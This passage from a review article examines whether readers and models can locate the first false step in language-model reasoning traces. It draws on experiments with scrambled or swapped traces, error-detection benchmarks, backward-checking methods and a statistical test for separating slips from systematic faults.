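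iGSM makes such coincidences unusually common. Every quantity is one of only 23 numbers, and a single zero can wipe out everything multiplied by it. About 15 per cent of the problems have the answer 0. In ordinary mathematics a wrong quantity would less often leave the answer intact, so the figure of 31.6 per cent says little about how often this happens elsewhere. The share of format errors is also large, since 352 of the 750 traces could not be parsed at all. Some of these were trivial, such as a capital U where the trace had defined a lower-case u.

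The program can also accept false steps because it does not check how a step combines its inputs. In one trace it marked as valid, the model had multiplied the number of crocodiles by the number of bones in a lizard, and the number of lizards by the number of bones in a crocodile. The answer was wrong, and a competent reader would have found a false step.

### Does a short solution show planning?

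Puduppully and colleagues also question Ye and colleagues' inference that the near-absence of unnecessary steps shows planning, because the training solutions contained no unnecessary steps either. When Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on solutions that compute every quantity in the problem, only 40.2 per cent of its traces on 15-operation problems were free of unnecessary steps, compared with 99.9 per cent for the original model.

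Each training question also asked for the quantity at the very end of the chain of dependencies, so a model that always computed towards the end of the chain would seem to select what the question required. To distinguish these two behaviours, the researchers kept the text of each problem and changed the question to ask for a different quantity. At 20 operations, the share of correct answers with unnecessary steps rose from 0.4 to 3.7 per cent, and in problems with more irrelevant facts from 1.3 to 9.6 per cent. At least 89 per cent of the unnecessary quantities belonged to the chain for the original question.

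Puduppully and colleagues conclude that the short solutions come from how the questions are posed. Their figures support a weaker claim, because even in the harder condition about 90 per cent of the correct answers to changed questions had no unnecessary steps. The model seems to select only the necessary steps most of the time, with some tendency to continue towards the end of the chain. A reader who found one of these extra steps might mistake it for a planning error on that question, when it partly reflects a tendency learned in training.

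### Swapped, scrambled and missing traces

To find out how much the content of the traces mattered, Puduppully and colleagues trained more models on damaged traces. Some learned from traces from other problems. For others, the researchers shuffled the tokens in the opening sentences of each trace and left the rest intact. One model learned to give the answer with no trace. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

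| Training trace | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct trace | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% scrambled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| First 50% scrambled | 93.5 | 42.9 | 18.4 | 15.0 |
| All sentences scrambled | 66.6 | 4.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Trace from another problem | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
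| No trace | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

The models trained on other problems' traces never wrote a valid trace, but still answered about 82 per cent of questions correctly within the training range. The model trained without traces scored 87.6 per cent, so the irrelevant traces did not help. Both averages depend heavily on easy problems, since nearly half of the test set needed four operations or fewer. At exactly 15 operations, the swapped-trace model was right 19.9 per cent of the time, not far above the roughly 15 per cent it would get by always answering 0.

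This differs from the original maze experiments, where swapped traces beat having no traces by more than 70 percentage points. A related difference is that swapped traces generalized well to new kinds of maze but not to longer word problems. Puduppully and colleagues suggest one reason, which fits the necessity argument: a new maze has a different layout within the same grid, while a longer word problem needs more steps in sequence.

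The scrambled traces are stronger evidence that a trace can be useful without being readable. A model trained on traces with the first 30 per cent of sentences scrambled wrote a jumble of names, numbers and punctuation, followed by orderly steps. None of its traces passed the checks, but it answered 74.9 per cent of 15-operation problems correctly, three times the rate with no trace. The model may have worked out the early quantities internally or used the values still present in the jumble. In either case, a reader could not find a first false step in the jumble, because it contains no steps.

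### Where this leaves the first false step

In one word problem, each bass has 11 of a certain bone and each shark has the same number of another, and the question is how many bones a shark has. A model trained on swapped traces wrote three lines about canned peas and canned broth, all with the value 0, and answered 11. The first false step is in line 1, so t_err = 1. If the model had answered 12, t_err would still have been 1, and the line about canned peas would not have helped explain the 12.

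That trace is clearly not a record of the model's procedure, but traces that look reasonable are more troublesome. In one trace from a model trained on correct solutions, the number of document boxes in a backpack should have been 0, but the model copied 17 from the previous line. A reader would correctly mark that line as the first false step and might diagnose a habit of copying the nearest number, even though the model never used the 17 again and its final answer did not depend on it.

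It isn't known how often this happens when the answer is wrong. The breakdown by Puduppully and colleagues covers only correct answers, where any error must have been harmless.

Readers may also be too easily persuaded by the text. Kambhampati and colleagues describe a study in which people saw a model's answers to questions they could not check themselves. When people also saw the trace or a summary of it, they trusted both right and wrong answers more, and so accepted more wrong ones.

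### Replies to the sceptics

Puduppully and colleagues acknowledge several of the strongest qualifications themselves. They did not measure faithfulness, and a model that writes an invalid trace may still have done useful reasoning internally. Their models are small and the problems synthetic, so they think it would be wrong to extrapolate directly to the most capable systems. They also did not fully reproduce the performance that Ye and colleagues reported. At 23 operations, 39.7 per cent of their model's solutions had both a correct answer and a valid trace, compared with 76.8 per cent for Ye and colleagues. A better-trained model might show a smaller gap between answers and traces, although training for twice as long barely changed the gap.

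Models trained on correct traces were also far more accurate than models trained on damaged ones. On problems of 23 operations, a model trained on correct traces answered 58.0 per cent correctly, while models trained on other problems' traces did little better than always answering 0. This gap would be hard to explain if the content of the steps made no difference.

Even on the hardest problems, a trace's validity helped predict whether its answer was correct. Of the 1,735 valid traces at 23 operations, 94 per cent led to correct answers, compared with 32 per cent of the 2,361 invalid ones. A reader who found a false step would have had good reason to doubt the answer, but could not have been sure it was wrong.

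A more basic objection to the experiments with swapped traces is that a model trained on irrelevant traces probably learns to ignore them. This reveals little about a model trained on relevant traces, which could depend on every line it writes. Ye and colleagues' probes suggest that the internal state of networks trained on correct solutions often does track the written steps. The swapped-trace experiments therefore show that a fluent trace and a correct answer are not enough to establish that a model depends on its trace, but they leave open whether models trained in the usual way do.

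Much of this evidence also comes from overlapping teams. Kambhampati is an author of the position paper, the maze study and the iGSM study. Arcuschin and colleagues, who worked separately and tested widely used models, reach a more moderate conclusion. They found most responses faithful by their measure, and consider traces more useful for exposing unreliable answers than for certifying good ones. A reader can expose an unreliable answer by recognizing a false step, without knowing what caused the answer.

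## Can readers agree on where a trace first goes wrong?

Readers can agree that a trace contains a false step but disagree about which one. Some disagreements come from mistakes, such as overlooking an error or misunderstanding the physics. Others arise because "where the trace goes wrong" has more than one meaning, so careful readers who apply different rules will choose different steps.

### Three rules for choosing the step

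Yeadon and colleagues gave their annotators an example for which the rules give different results. A body falls from a height R, but step 2 of the trace gives the height as 2R, and the later steps use 2R consistently. A separate mistake in step 7, about a relative displacement, determines the numerical answer.

Under Yeadon and colleagues' rule, the annotator chooses step 2 because it contradicts the problem and nothing before it is false, even though the later mistake did more damage.

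A reader who wants the step most responsible for the wrong answer chooses step 7. To justify that choice, the reader has to imagine correcting one mistake at a time. The trace would still go wrong at step 7 if only the height were corrected. Correcting only step 7 would fix the answer if the height no longer affected it. Otherwise, neither correction would be enough, and the reader would have to judge which mistake mattered more.

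Readers search for an originating error by working backwards from a visible failure, so what they find depends on which failure they start from. A reader who notices 2R in a late equation will trace it to step 2, while one who starts from the wrong answer will reach step 7, or perhaps an earlier step that set up the displacement badly without stating anything false.

| Rule | Step chosen | What the reader has to know |
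|---|---|---|
| First false step | 2 | Whether each step is true |
| Step most responsible for the answer | 7 | What the answer would have been if a step had been different |
| Originating error | 2 or 7 | Which failure to explain, and how it arose |

All three rules pick the same step when a trace contains a single mistake that is false as soon as it appears and makes the final answer wrong.

Readers looking for the earliest error can still disagree about what counts as an error. In *ProcessBench*, a collection of annotated mathematics solutions, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) count a step as wrong if it lacks a justification that the solution needs, but Yeadon and colleagues do not. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) describe a tool that flags a factual claim for the user to check when a web search finds conflicting evidence or no evidence.

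Suppose step 4 of a proof states a plausible formula without deriving it, and step 6 contains a wrong sum. Yeadon and colleagues would label step 6 as the first error, while Zheng and colleagues would label step 4 if the proof depended on the missing derivation. Their labels would differ because they use different criteria for an error, even though both read the trace correctly.

### Exploration, repairs and abandoned attempts

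Long traces often contain attempts that the model later drops. Yeadon and colleagues decided to label false claims in these attempts, even claims that are later corrected. They made this decision after a pilot study in which exploration caused more disagreement than anything else the annotators discussed.

One of their traces concerns the maximal "Choi rank" of a quantum channel, a number that describes the channel's structure. The model wrote that a certain channel had rank one. Several steps later, it calculated that the rank was d and reached the correct bound. The rank-one statement is the first false step, but a reader looking for the step that caused a wrong answer would find nothing to label, because the answer is right.

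In eight of the 24 traces with a correct answer and a false step, the error was in an exploratory branch or was explicitly repaired. An annotator who ignored such errors would call all eight traces clean.

Chen and colleagues first separate sentences that make a checkable claim, such as "this approach works because energy is conserved", from sentences that do not, such as "Let us consider this approach". Their tool checks only the claims. This makes exploration easier to handle, but leaves open whether a false claim still matters after the model has withdrawn it.

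*Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents DeltaBench, which divides each long trace into sections that each deal with one subtask. Annotators separately mark whether each section starts a new strategy, helps towards the answer, contains an error, and reflects on earlier work. They judged 27 per cent of the sections redundant and about 68 per cent of the reflections useless, most of which would not be recorded if they labelled only the first error.

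Readers also find such traces hard to follow. Chen and colleagues asked nine experienced users to diagnose a trace that contained errors. Some started with the model's plan, others with its main assumptions or with passages where it repeated itself. Four said they could not connect premises to conclusions. The survey was small and used only one example, but it suggests that people may miss the first error because they don't read a long trace from start to finish.

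### How often people choose the same step

In the pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, six annotators with worked examples and a training video independently read 18 traces from six physics questions. For the main study, the researchers compared physicists' labels for 174 of the 237 traces with labels from a process involving two models. Claude Opus 4.8 labelled every trace, GPT-5.5 challenged those labels, and Claude replied. GPT-5.5 also labelled traces independently, and Claude gave a final verdict after seeing all the labels and arguments.

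| Question | Pilot: agreement between pairs of annotators | Main study: agreement between human and AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Is the final answer correct? | 93.0% | 95.6% |
| Does the trace contain an error? | 85.9% | 79.3% |
| Which step is the first false one? | 43.4% | 51.4% |
| The same, allowing a difference of one step | 64.3% | not reported |

The 51.4 per cent agreement covers only traces in which both sets of labels named a step. Choosing steps at random would have produced 15.1 per cent agreement, so the two sets were about 43 per cent of the way from chance to perfect agreement. The labels clearly help locate errors, but a single reader's choice of step is an unreliable basis for a diagnosis.

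The lead author settled the disagreements without seeing which side had proposed each label, sometimes after consulting other models. He set the label himself for 42 of the 237 traces. These included 16 of the 24 traces that had a correct answer but a false step, so the labels for that group depend heavily on one person's judgement.

In the pilot, the researchers also asked annotators to name the type of each error. Two categories accounted for 74.5 per cent of the 98 judgements, and the researchers dropped the question. They also dropped a rating of the trace's coherence because 92.2 per cent of the ratings were identical. These results may reflect the categories on offer, and other researchers have tried many more.

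Mathematicians disagree too, though *ProcessBench* makes this less visible. Zheng and colleagues gave each solution to three experts with doctoral-level training. If the three did not choose the same step, more experts read the solution until three agreed. The researchers discarded a solution if five readers could not produce three matching labels, which happened with about 30 per cent of all solutions.

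The first three experts agreed on 66.7 per cent of the retained erroneous solutions to grade-school problems, but on only 47.8 per cent of those to problems from Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level collection. For retained solutions without errors, the figures were 95.9 and 80.1 per cent. Agreement across all the solutions must have been lower, since these percentages leave out solutions the experts could not agree on.

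Zheng and colleagues also gave the experts the reference answers and solutions, because the experts hesitated when they were unsure how to solve a problem. The solutions probably made the labels more accurate, but they may also have drawn their attention to steps that departed from the standard method.

### From short puzzles to long traces

Researchers want models to find false steps because having people do it is slow and expensive. Tyen and colleagues (2023) ran an early test in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. They collected traces for five tasks with unambiguous errors, including sorting words, tracking shuffled objects and multistep arithmetic. The best models of the time struggled to find the first mistake, but they could often correct it when told where it was.

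Tyen and colleagues also trained a small classifier on errors from other tasks, and it found mistakes better than a prompted large model. The weakness therefore lay in finding the errors, at least on these puzzles. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) repeats the test with models trained to write long traces and concludes that these models have begun to recognize their own errors.

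*ProcessBench* moved the task to harder mathematics. It contains 3,400 solutions written by twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families. One solution looks for a whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. It correctly reduces 568° to 208°, then claims that cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which has the wrong sign. The step that uses this identity is the first false one. The next step, which turns cos(−28°) into cos 28°, is sound but leads towards 28 instead of the correct answer, 152.

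For each solution, a model has to name the earliest wrong step or say that there is none. Let a_e be the share of erroneous solutions for which it names the right step, and a_c the share of correct solutions that it accepts. Its score, called F1, is

F1 = 2a_e a_c / (a_e + a_c).

A model that accepted every trace would have a_c = 1 and a_e = 0, and would score 0. To score well, a model has to find errors without flagging correct steps.

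The first results compared process reward models with critics. A process reward model is trained to score each step, and the first step with a low score counts as the error. A critic is a general language model that reads the whole solution and identifies the first incorrect step.

| Model | Kind | Grade-school problems | Omni-MATH | Average of four sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | Process reward model | 47.9 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
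| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | Process reward model | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| GPT-4o | Critic | 79.2 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Critic | 88.0 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
| o1-mini | Critic | 93.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

The two best critics were models trained to write long traces, which suggests that extra reasoning helps with finding errors as well as solving problems. Every model did worse on harder problems.

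Researchers were still using the collection in September 2026. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) introduces a training method that improved on an ordinary process reward model by 9.2 per cent in the same set-up. An older Qwen model, trained on many more step labels, was still the best overall. A model trained on automatically guessed labels did very badly, so human labels or good substitutes still seem to matter.

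High scores on *ProcessBench* may not carry over to long traces. The traces in DeltaBench average about 4,400 tokens and 16 sections, and a critic has to find every erroneous section, not just the first. GPT-4-turbo did best, with an F1 of 40.8. It found 57.2 per cent of the erroneous sections on average, but only 37.4 per cent of the sections it flagged contained errors. DeepSeek's R1 scored 28.4, and the best process reward model scored 29.2.

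DeltaBench's F1 measures something different from the F1 in *ProcessBench*, so the two scores are not directly comparable. On DeltaBench, He and colleagues found that critics did worse on traces of 4,000 to 7,000 tokens than on traces of 1,000 to 3,000. As a critic, R1 also scored 36 per cent lower on its own traces than on those of other models. The scores date from early 2025 and come from much weaker models than the best now available.

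### What happens when the reader knows the answer

Yeadon and colleagues tested newer models on newer traces. Eight models, which they call monitors, read the 237 physics solutions under several conditions. In one, a monitor saw only the problem and the trace. In another, it also saw the reference answer and was told that this answer was known to be correct, but warned that a correct answer does not guarantee sound reasoning.

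The researchers scored the monitors on how well they separated erroneous traces from clean ones. The measure, balanced accuracy, averages the share of erroneous traces flagged with the share of clean traces passed, so guessing gives 0.5. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.637 without the answer to 0.796 with it. The improvement in finding the step was smaller.

| Where the monitor placed the error | Without the answer | With the certified answer |
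|---|---|---|
| On the first false step | 26.1% | 37.9% |
| Too early | 14.7% | 11.0% |
| Too late | 20.9% | 34.7% |
| No error found | 38.3% | 16.5% |

The percentages cover the 107 erroneous traces. Without the answer, the monitors' localization was only about a fifth of the way from random to perfect. With it, they missed far fewer errors but placed many of the new flags too late in the trace. This would happen if monitors started from a wrong conclusion and worked backwards until they found a suspicious step, but the experiment does not establish that they do.

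A program that simply flagged every trace whose final answer differed from the reference would do better at detection, with a balanced accuracy of 0.888, without reading any physics. But it would never locate a step, and it would miss every false step in a trace with a correct answer. The monitors' results show a similar pattern. When given the certified answer, they flagged 30 percentage points more of the traces with wrong answers. They flagged 8 points fewer of the 24 traces with correct answers and false steps, though that difference could be due to chance.

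To separate checking the argument from checking the answer, the researchers kept the traces fixed and gave seven of the monitors false answers certified as correct. For 82 traces with wrong conclusions, the certified answer was the trace's own. The monitors flagged these traces 66 percentage points less often than when they were given the true answer, and 39 points less often than when they were given no answer. In 177 cases, a monitor had identified the exact false step when given no answer. Given the false answer, it passed the trace in 98 of those cases, compared with two when given the true answer certified as correct.

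The researchers then took 50 clean traces and, for each one, certified as correct a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question. This told the monitor that the trace's own answer was wrong, and flagging rose by 58 percentage points. In 165 of the 199 newly flagged cases, the monitor accounted for the supposedly wrong answer by faulting a sound step in the middle of the argument instead of the conclusion.

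Certified answers swayed even the strongest monitors. Anthropic's Fable 5 flagged 83 per cent of the traces with wrong conclusions when it saw no answer, but 19 per cent when the certificate matched the wrong conclusion. Trusting a certified answer is reasonable if the certificate is reliable, but it becomes a problem when an evaluator uses the resulting score to measure how well the monitor checks reasoning, especially since Yeadon and colleagues found many faulty answers in the source of their own questions.

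### Working backwards to the originating error

A monitor that reads forwards may accept a false step because it looks plausible, then flag a later step that inherits the mistake. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* describes PRO, a method that looks for such cases. PRO divides the trace into blocks and uses a language model to check each block in two directions.

The incoming check, I_i, is 1 if block i follows from the problem and the blocks already accepted, and 0 if it doesn't. The outgoing check, O_i, is 1 if block i gives a valid basis for block i + 1. A forward reader stops at

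τ_seq = min{i : I_i = 0},

while a reader who uses both checks stops at

τ_exp = min{i : I_i = 0 or O_i = 0}.

The pupil subtracting 158 from 403 adds ten to the units column without taking it from the column to the left. If each column is a block, the first false step is in the tens column, so I_1 = 1, I_2 = 0 and τ_seq = 2. But the pupil borrowed a ten in the first block, so that block doesn't support starting the tens column from 10. This makes O_1 = 0 and τ_exp = 1, the column where the pupil should have recorded the borrowing.

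The second check can only leave the stopping point where it is or move it earlier, sometimes too early. If the pupil borrowed correctly and then wrote 9 − 5 = 3, a strict outgoing check could again fail at the first block, although that block is correct.

PRO therefore treats the stopping point as a clue to the source of the error. When a block passes the incoming check but fails the outgoing one, PRO splits that block and the next into smaller pieces and checks them again. If the conflict remains, it uses a language model to pick up to five possible sources from the whole trace. It then rewrites each of these blocks, tests whether the rewrite removes the conflict, and ranks the candidates by the results.

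The researchers compared PRO with GoV, which only checks blocks in order. The table shows the percentage of erroneous traces in which each method correctly identified the failed step.

| Model doing the checking | School mathematics: GoV | School mathematics: PRO | Medicine: GoV | Medicine: PRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68.1 | 68.1 | 27.6 | 40.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 71.0 | 76.8 | 28.9 | 38.2 |
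| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.7 | 80.7 | 33.8 | 42.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 68.6 | 70.5 | 12.4 | 27.1 |

The mathematics traces are the grade-school part of *ProcessBench*, which has only 207 erroneous solutions, so the one-point gain with DeepSeek amounts to two traces. With the smaller Qwen model, PRO found no more errors than GoV and rejected slightly more correct solutions. The medical gains are larger, but PRO also rejected more correct medical traces with all four models.

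A third test used sums over triangles of numbers, with errors planted in half the traces. On the smallest triangles, GoV scored 99.4 and PRO 98.4. On the largest, GoV scored 46.6 and PRO 56.5. Looking backwards seems to help more when there are more steps between an error and the point where it becomes obvious.

Much of PRO's accuracy depends on the final ranking. Without it, the smaller Qwen model identified the right step in 44.9 per cent of the erroneous mathematics traces, compared with 68.1 per cent with the full method and 56.3 per cent without any of PRO's three additions. The outgoing check may therefore reduce accuracy unless something later corrects its early guesses.

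None of these tests separately labels the originating error. The mathematics labels mark the earliest wrong step, and the researchers planted the errors in the other two sets. PRO is therefore better evidence that later steps can help a reader find an earlier false step than that anyone can trace an error to a step before anything false appears.

### Models locating their own errors

*Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* uses a model's judgement of its own traces for training. When the model fails a problem, it reads its trace as a numbered list of thoughts and names the first wrong one. A program deletes that thought and everything after it, and the model writes several new continuations from the remaining text. Training then makes the successful continuations more likely, without changing how the model writes the text before them.

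The theory behind the method uses yet another definition of a step worth finding. It calls a position x in a trace improvable if

max_y A(x, y) ≥ τ,

where A(x, y) is how much choosing y as the next thought would raise the expected reward above the model's usual result, and τ is a threshold. This definition concerns the model's prospects, not the truth of any sentence. In practice, the model's own choice of its first wrong thought stands in for the formula.

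The researchers checked the choices of one model, OLMo-3-7B, against those of Claude Opus 4.5 on programming problems. The traces had about 17 thoughts on average. In roughly half the cases, OLMo picked the same thought as Claude or an earlier one, so the text it kept contained no error by Claude's judgement. In those cases, at least one of four new continuations succeeded 28.7 per cent of the time, compared with 16.3 per cent when the kept text did contain an error.

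This test is more lenient than requiring a model to name the exact step. A model that always chose its first thought would always keep error-free text but throw away all its useful work. Rough localization seems to be enough for training. Models trained this way generally did better than models that restarted from a random thought, and they learned two to three times as fast on the programming problems.

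The form of the trace also matters. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) compares traces that a model writes as separate thoughts with ordinary continuous ones. The text kept after the model located its own errors was error-free in 60 to 80 per cent of cases with separate thoughts, and in 30 to 45 per cent with continuous text. Three other models supplied the reference labels, so blind spots the models share could make the results look better than human readers would judge them.

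### Noise and differences of definition

Researchers can isolate reading mistakes by using traces in which every rule for locating the first error picks the same step. *Where did the Reasoning Go Wrong?* introduces a set of visual puzzles, each with a trace that contains exactly one error, but models often fail to find it. The puzzles that Tyen and colleagues used also left little room for disagreement about where the error was. Failures on puzzles like these are noise, because a more capable or more careful reader would avoid them.

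Yeadon and colleagues also had a small sample of this kind, 19 traces on which the human label, the AI label and the final label all named the same step. The monitors found that step 38.2 per cent of the time without the answer and 63.2 per cent with it, compared with 26.1 and 37.9 per cent on all the erroneous traces. Unclear labels probably explain part of the monitors' poor results, although these 19 errors may also have been easier to spot. Most of the monitors' failures without the answer remained even where the labels agreed.

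Disagreements between neighbouring steps are harder to classify. Yeadon and colleagues report that two adjacent steps were often both defensible answers, for instance when one step implies a false assumption and the next states it. Allowing a difference of one step raised agreement in the pilot from 43.4 to 64.3 per cent. For the monitors, however, the same allowance improved results less than it would have for random guesses, so their wrong answers were not mostly one step off.

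Other disagreements would remain however carefully people read. Two readers may disagree about whether a missing justification, or a false claim corrected later in the trace, counts as an error. They need to choose a rule, because adding more readers would only show which rule is more popular.

Automatic labels can follow a different rule without anyone noticing. Math-Shepherd labelled each step by estimating how often a model continuing from it reached the correct answer. A false claim would get a good label if the model usually recovered from it, and a true step would get a bad one if the model usually failed to finish that approach. Zheng and colleagues give this as one reason for Math-Shepherd's low score, because more than half of the solutions with correct answers in their hardest set contained a false step. Math-Shepherd's model may have scored low partly because it learned one labelling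 rule well and was tested on another.

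## Do error categories separate slips from systematic faults?

Researchers have drawn up many lists of categories for the first false step in a trace. Most of these categories can't separate a slip from a systematic fault, because they describe a single step and both can produce exactly the same one. Telling them apart requires running the model again.

### What the categories sort

In *PRMBench*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) tested whether process reward models detect different kinds of mistake. They had GPT-4o rewrite correct solutions to mathematics problems so that each contained a particular type of error. Eight of the benchmark's nine categories contain errors, including redundant steps, circular arguments, contradictions between steps, missing conditions and false statements made with great confidence. The ninth contains no errors and tests whether a model accepts several correct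 solutions to the same problem.

The error types overlap. Song and colleagues define both an overconfident error and the use of a theorem outside its proper domain as kinds of false statement. A wrong formula stated with confidence could therefore fit several types, and its label depends on which instruction GPT-4o received.

*MMErroR* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) sorts mistakes on questions about images by supposed cause: misreading the picture, misusing outside knowledge, misunderstanding the question or reasoning badly. GPT-5 put one error into each trace, and human reviewers threw out traces with incoherent errors, wrong labels or errors that fitted more than one category. The first round of review cut 10,000 traces to 3,929, and later checks left 1,997. Even on these unusually clear cases, the best of 12 models named the right category only 66.65 per cent of the time, compared with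 76 to 90 per cent for human experts.

*ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) studies errors that models made themselves. In the ErrorMap method, a language model reads a wrong response alongside the question, any reference answer and other models' correct responses. It then labels the first major error that caused the failure, and further passes group these labels into categories. Applying the method to about 7,000 failures by 83 models on 35 datasets produced ErrorAtlas, a list of 17 categories.

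The fourth scheme comes from *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (2025), which tested whether four models trained to write long traces could predict what short programs would do. Annotators marked the program statement where each failed trace first departed from the program's real behaviour, then gave a broader reason why the whole trace went wrong. Code suits this work because anyone can run the program and compare the results.

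| Taxonomy | Categories | What they sort by | Origin of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PRMBench* | Nine, one of them free of errors | Content of the error and form of the argument | GPT-4o inserted them |
| *MMErroR* | Four | Supposed cause | GPT-5 inserted them |
| ErrorAtlas | 17, from computation to formatting and refusal | Mostly content, with some form and supposed cause | Natural |
| *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* | Two levels: the first wrong statement, and the failure of the whole trace | Content at the first level, supposed cause at the second | Natural |

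When researchers insert errors themselves, they know where the errors are and can balance the types. *ReasoningLens* (2026) uses GPT-5.4 to insert errors into long traces because natural errors are spread very unevenly across types. Chan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Fine-Grained Error Detection in Multimodal Reasoning*, annotated each of 907 questions with nine types of error and found that even the strongest process reward models for images and text identified errors with about 30 per cent accuracy.

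An inserted error can't be a slip or a systematic fault, because no model made it while trying to solve the problem. GPT-4o wrote a contradiction because the researchers asked for one. The error frequencies are artificial too. Knowledge errors make up 44 per cent of *MMErroR*, which reflects what GPT-5 wrote and what the reviewers kept. These collections are useful for finding which mistakes a checker misses. For example, the process reward model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.6 on overconfident false statements in *PRMBench* and 50.4 on redundant steps.

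Natural errors avoid this problem, but their labels are less certain. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues had a second model choose between the label ErrorMap had assigned and another picked at random, and it selected the assigned label about 92 per cent of the time. This test is easy because a random label is often clearly wrong. Human annotators have struggled with error labels too, and Yeadon and colleagues dropped error types from their study after the pilot.

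### One label, two kinds of failure

Better agreement on labels would still leave the main difficulty of separating slips from systematic faults. ErrorAtlas's "computation error" category covers both miscalculations and faulty derivations. The label fits a line such as "17 × 6 = 62", where the correct product is 102, whether the error is a slip or a systematic fault.

A model that gets 17 × 6 wrong may know how to multiply and have written a wrong digit this once, or it may follow a faulty rule, such as never adding the carry. With that rule, it multiplies 7 by 6 to get 42 and writes the 2, then multiplies 1 by 6 to get 6 but doesn't add the 4, so it answers 62 instead of 102. A current frontier model is unlikely to have such a rule, but the example keeps the arithmetic short.

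The same ambiguity affects comparisons between models. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 Pro made fewer computation errors than Gemini 1.5 Flash on one group of benchmarks. The larger model may have stopped following some wrong method, or it may simply have made fewer lapses. The category would shrink either way, but the difference matters to developers because more training examples of the right method might correct a wrong method and do little to reduce lapses.

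Categories based on supposed cause seem more promising, but the annotator usually infers the cause from the same sentence. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake*, a 2026 study of pupils' errors, includes a word problem that shows why this is risky. Julia buys a package of spoons, and her husband gives her 5 more. She uses 3 to sample her stew and has 12 left to set the table. The package must have held 12 + 3 − 5 = 10 spoons, but the recorded wrong answer is 4.

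Two solvers might both write only "12 − 5 − 3 = 4" for different reasons. One could misread the story and think that 3 more spoons arrived, so that the package plus 5 plus 3 makes 12. The other could understand the story but still subtract both numbers from 12, because the word "used" seems to call for subtraction. In *MMErroR*'s terms, the first solver has misunderstood the question and the second has reasoned badly.

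A new problem would separate them. If Julia starts with 10 spoons, gets 5 and uses 3, the solver who misreads "used" will answer 18. The other solver will probably give the correct answer, 12, because this problem doesn't require working backwards.

### How to test for a systematic fault

The spoon example follows Brown and Burton's approach to children's subtraction. For a language model, the test can go as follows.

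1. Locate the first false step and keep the text before it.
2. State a wrong rule that would produce the step, precisely enough for a program to follow it. For 17 × 6 = 62, the rule is to multiply each digit and never add the carry.
3. Delete the false step and have the model write it again many times from the same preceding text.
4. Use the rule to calculate exact answers to new problems, and only then give those problems to the model.

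The third step measures how repeatable the error is. If the model writes 62 once in 30 attempts and 102 in the rest, the original error was probably a slip. If it writes 62 in 28 of the 30, the failure is repeatable on that input. The attempts must be sampled with some randomness, because always picking the most probable token normally produces the same output each time.

A repeatable failure may still have no general rule behind it. The model might have learned a wrong product for 17 × 6 and multiply everything else correctly, or it might be responding to something in the earlier text. The fourth step therefore uses new problems in new conversations. The no-carry rule predicts 148 instead of 168 for 24 × 7, and 122 instead of 152 for 38 × 4. It predicts the correct answer, 48, for 12 × 4, which has nothing to carry, so a model that gets 12 × 4 wrong has some other problem.

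The analyst needs to predict the exact digits of the model's answer, because a prediction that the model will just fail on problems with a carry would also come true for a model that makes unrelated mistakes on hard sums.

### How unlikely a run of matches is

Suppose a model has no faulty rule and simply slips on one problem in ten, and that each slip is equally likely to give any of nine wrong answers. The chance that it gives the predicted wrong answer on a particular problem is 1/10 × 1/9 = 1/90. If the problems are independent, the chance of exactly eight matches on ten problems is

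C(10, 8) × (1/90)⁸ × (89/90)² ≈ 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁴,

where C(10, 8) = 45 is the number of ways to choose the eight problems. Slips would produce such a result about once in a hundred trillion attempts.

Real slips are not distributed so evenly. Someone who knows how to multiply may occasionally forget a carry and get exactly the answer the faulty rule predicts. The table shows how the calculation changes.

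| How often the model slips | Share of slips that give the predicted answer | Chance of exactly 8 matches in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 problem in 10 | 1 in 9 | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 1 problem in 10 | All | 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1 problem in 2 | 1 in 9 | 3.6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 1 problem in 2 | All | 0.044 |

In the last row, eight matches are no longer surprising. But a model that forgets the carry on half of all problems already has something close to a systematic fault, so slips and systematic faults differ partly in degree. An analyst needs to report how often the predicted answer appears and measure the ordinary error rate on comparable problems that the rule doesn't affect.

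A tiny probability rules out chance but doesn't prove the rule. Another rule might give the same eight answers, so the new problems should include some on which the likely rules disagree. The analyst also has to choose the rule in advance, because someone who tries thousands of rules on the same ten answers will eventually find one that fits well by chance.

### One wrong answer, several procedures

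In *Many Paths to the Same Mistake*, Ikram, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for alternative explanations of wrong answers on a larger scale. They took mathematics problems with recorded wrong answers and had Claude Sonnet 4 play a confident seventh-grade pupil. For each wrong answer, the model wrote up to 12 short traces, each based on one plausible mistake that would lead to that answer.

To check the traces, they removed the final answers and gave the rest to a small Llama model they had trained to continue flawed reasoning without correcting it. The model reached the intended wrong answer from 11,397 of 26,584 traces (42.9 per cent). A separate judge model gave 67.3 per cent of the traces the highest score for realism. Many traces therefore seemed believable as mistakes but did not lead to the wrong answer they were supposed to explain.

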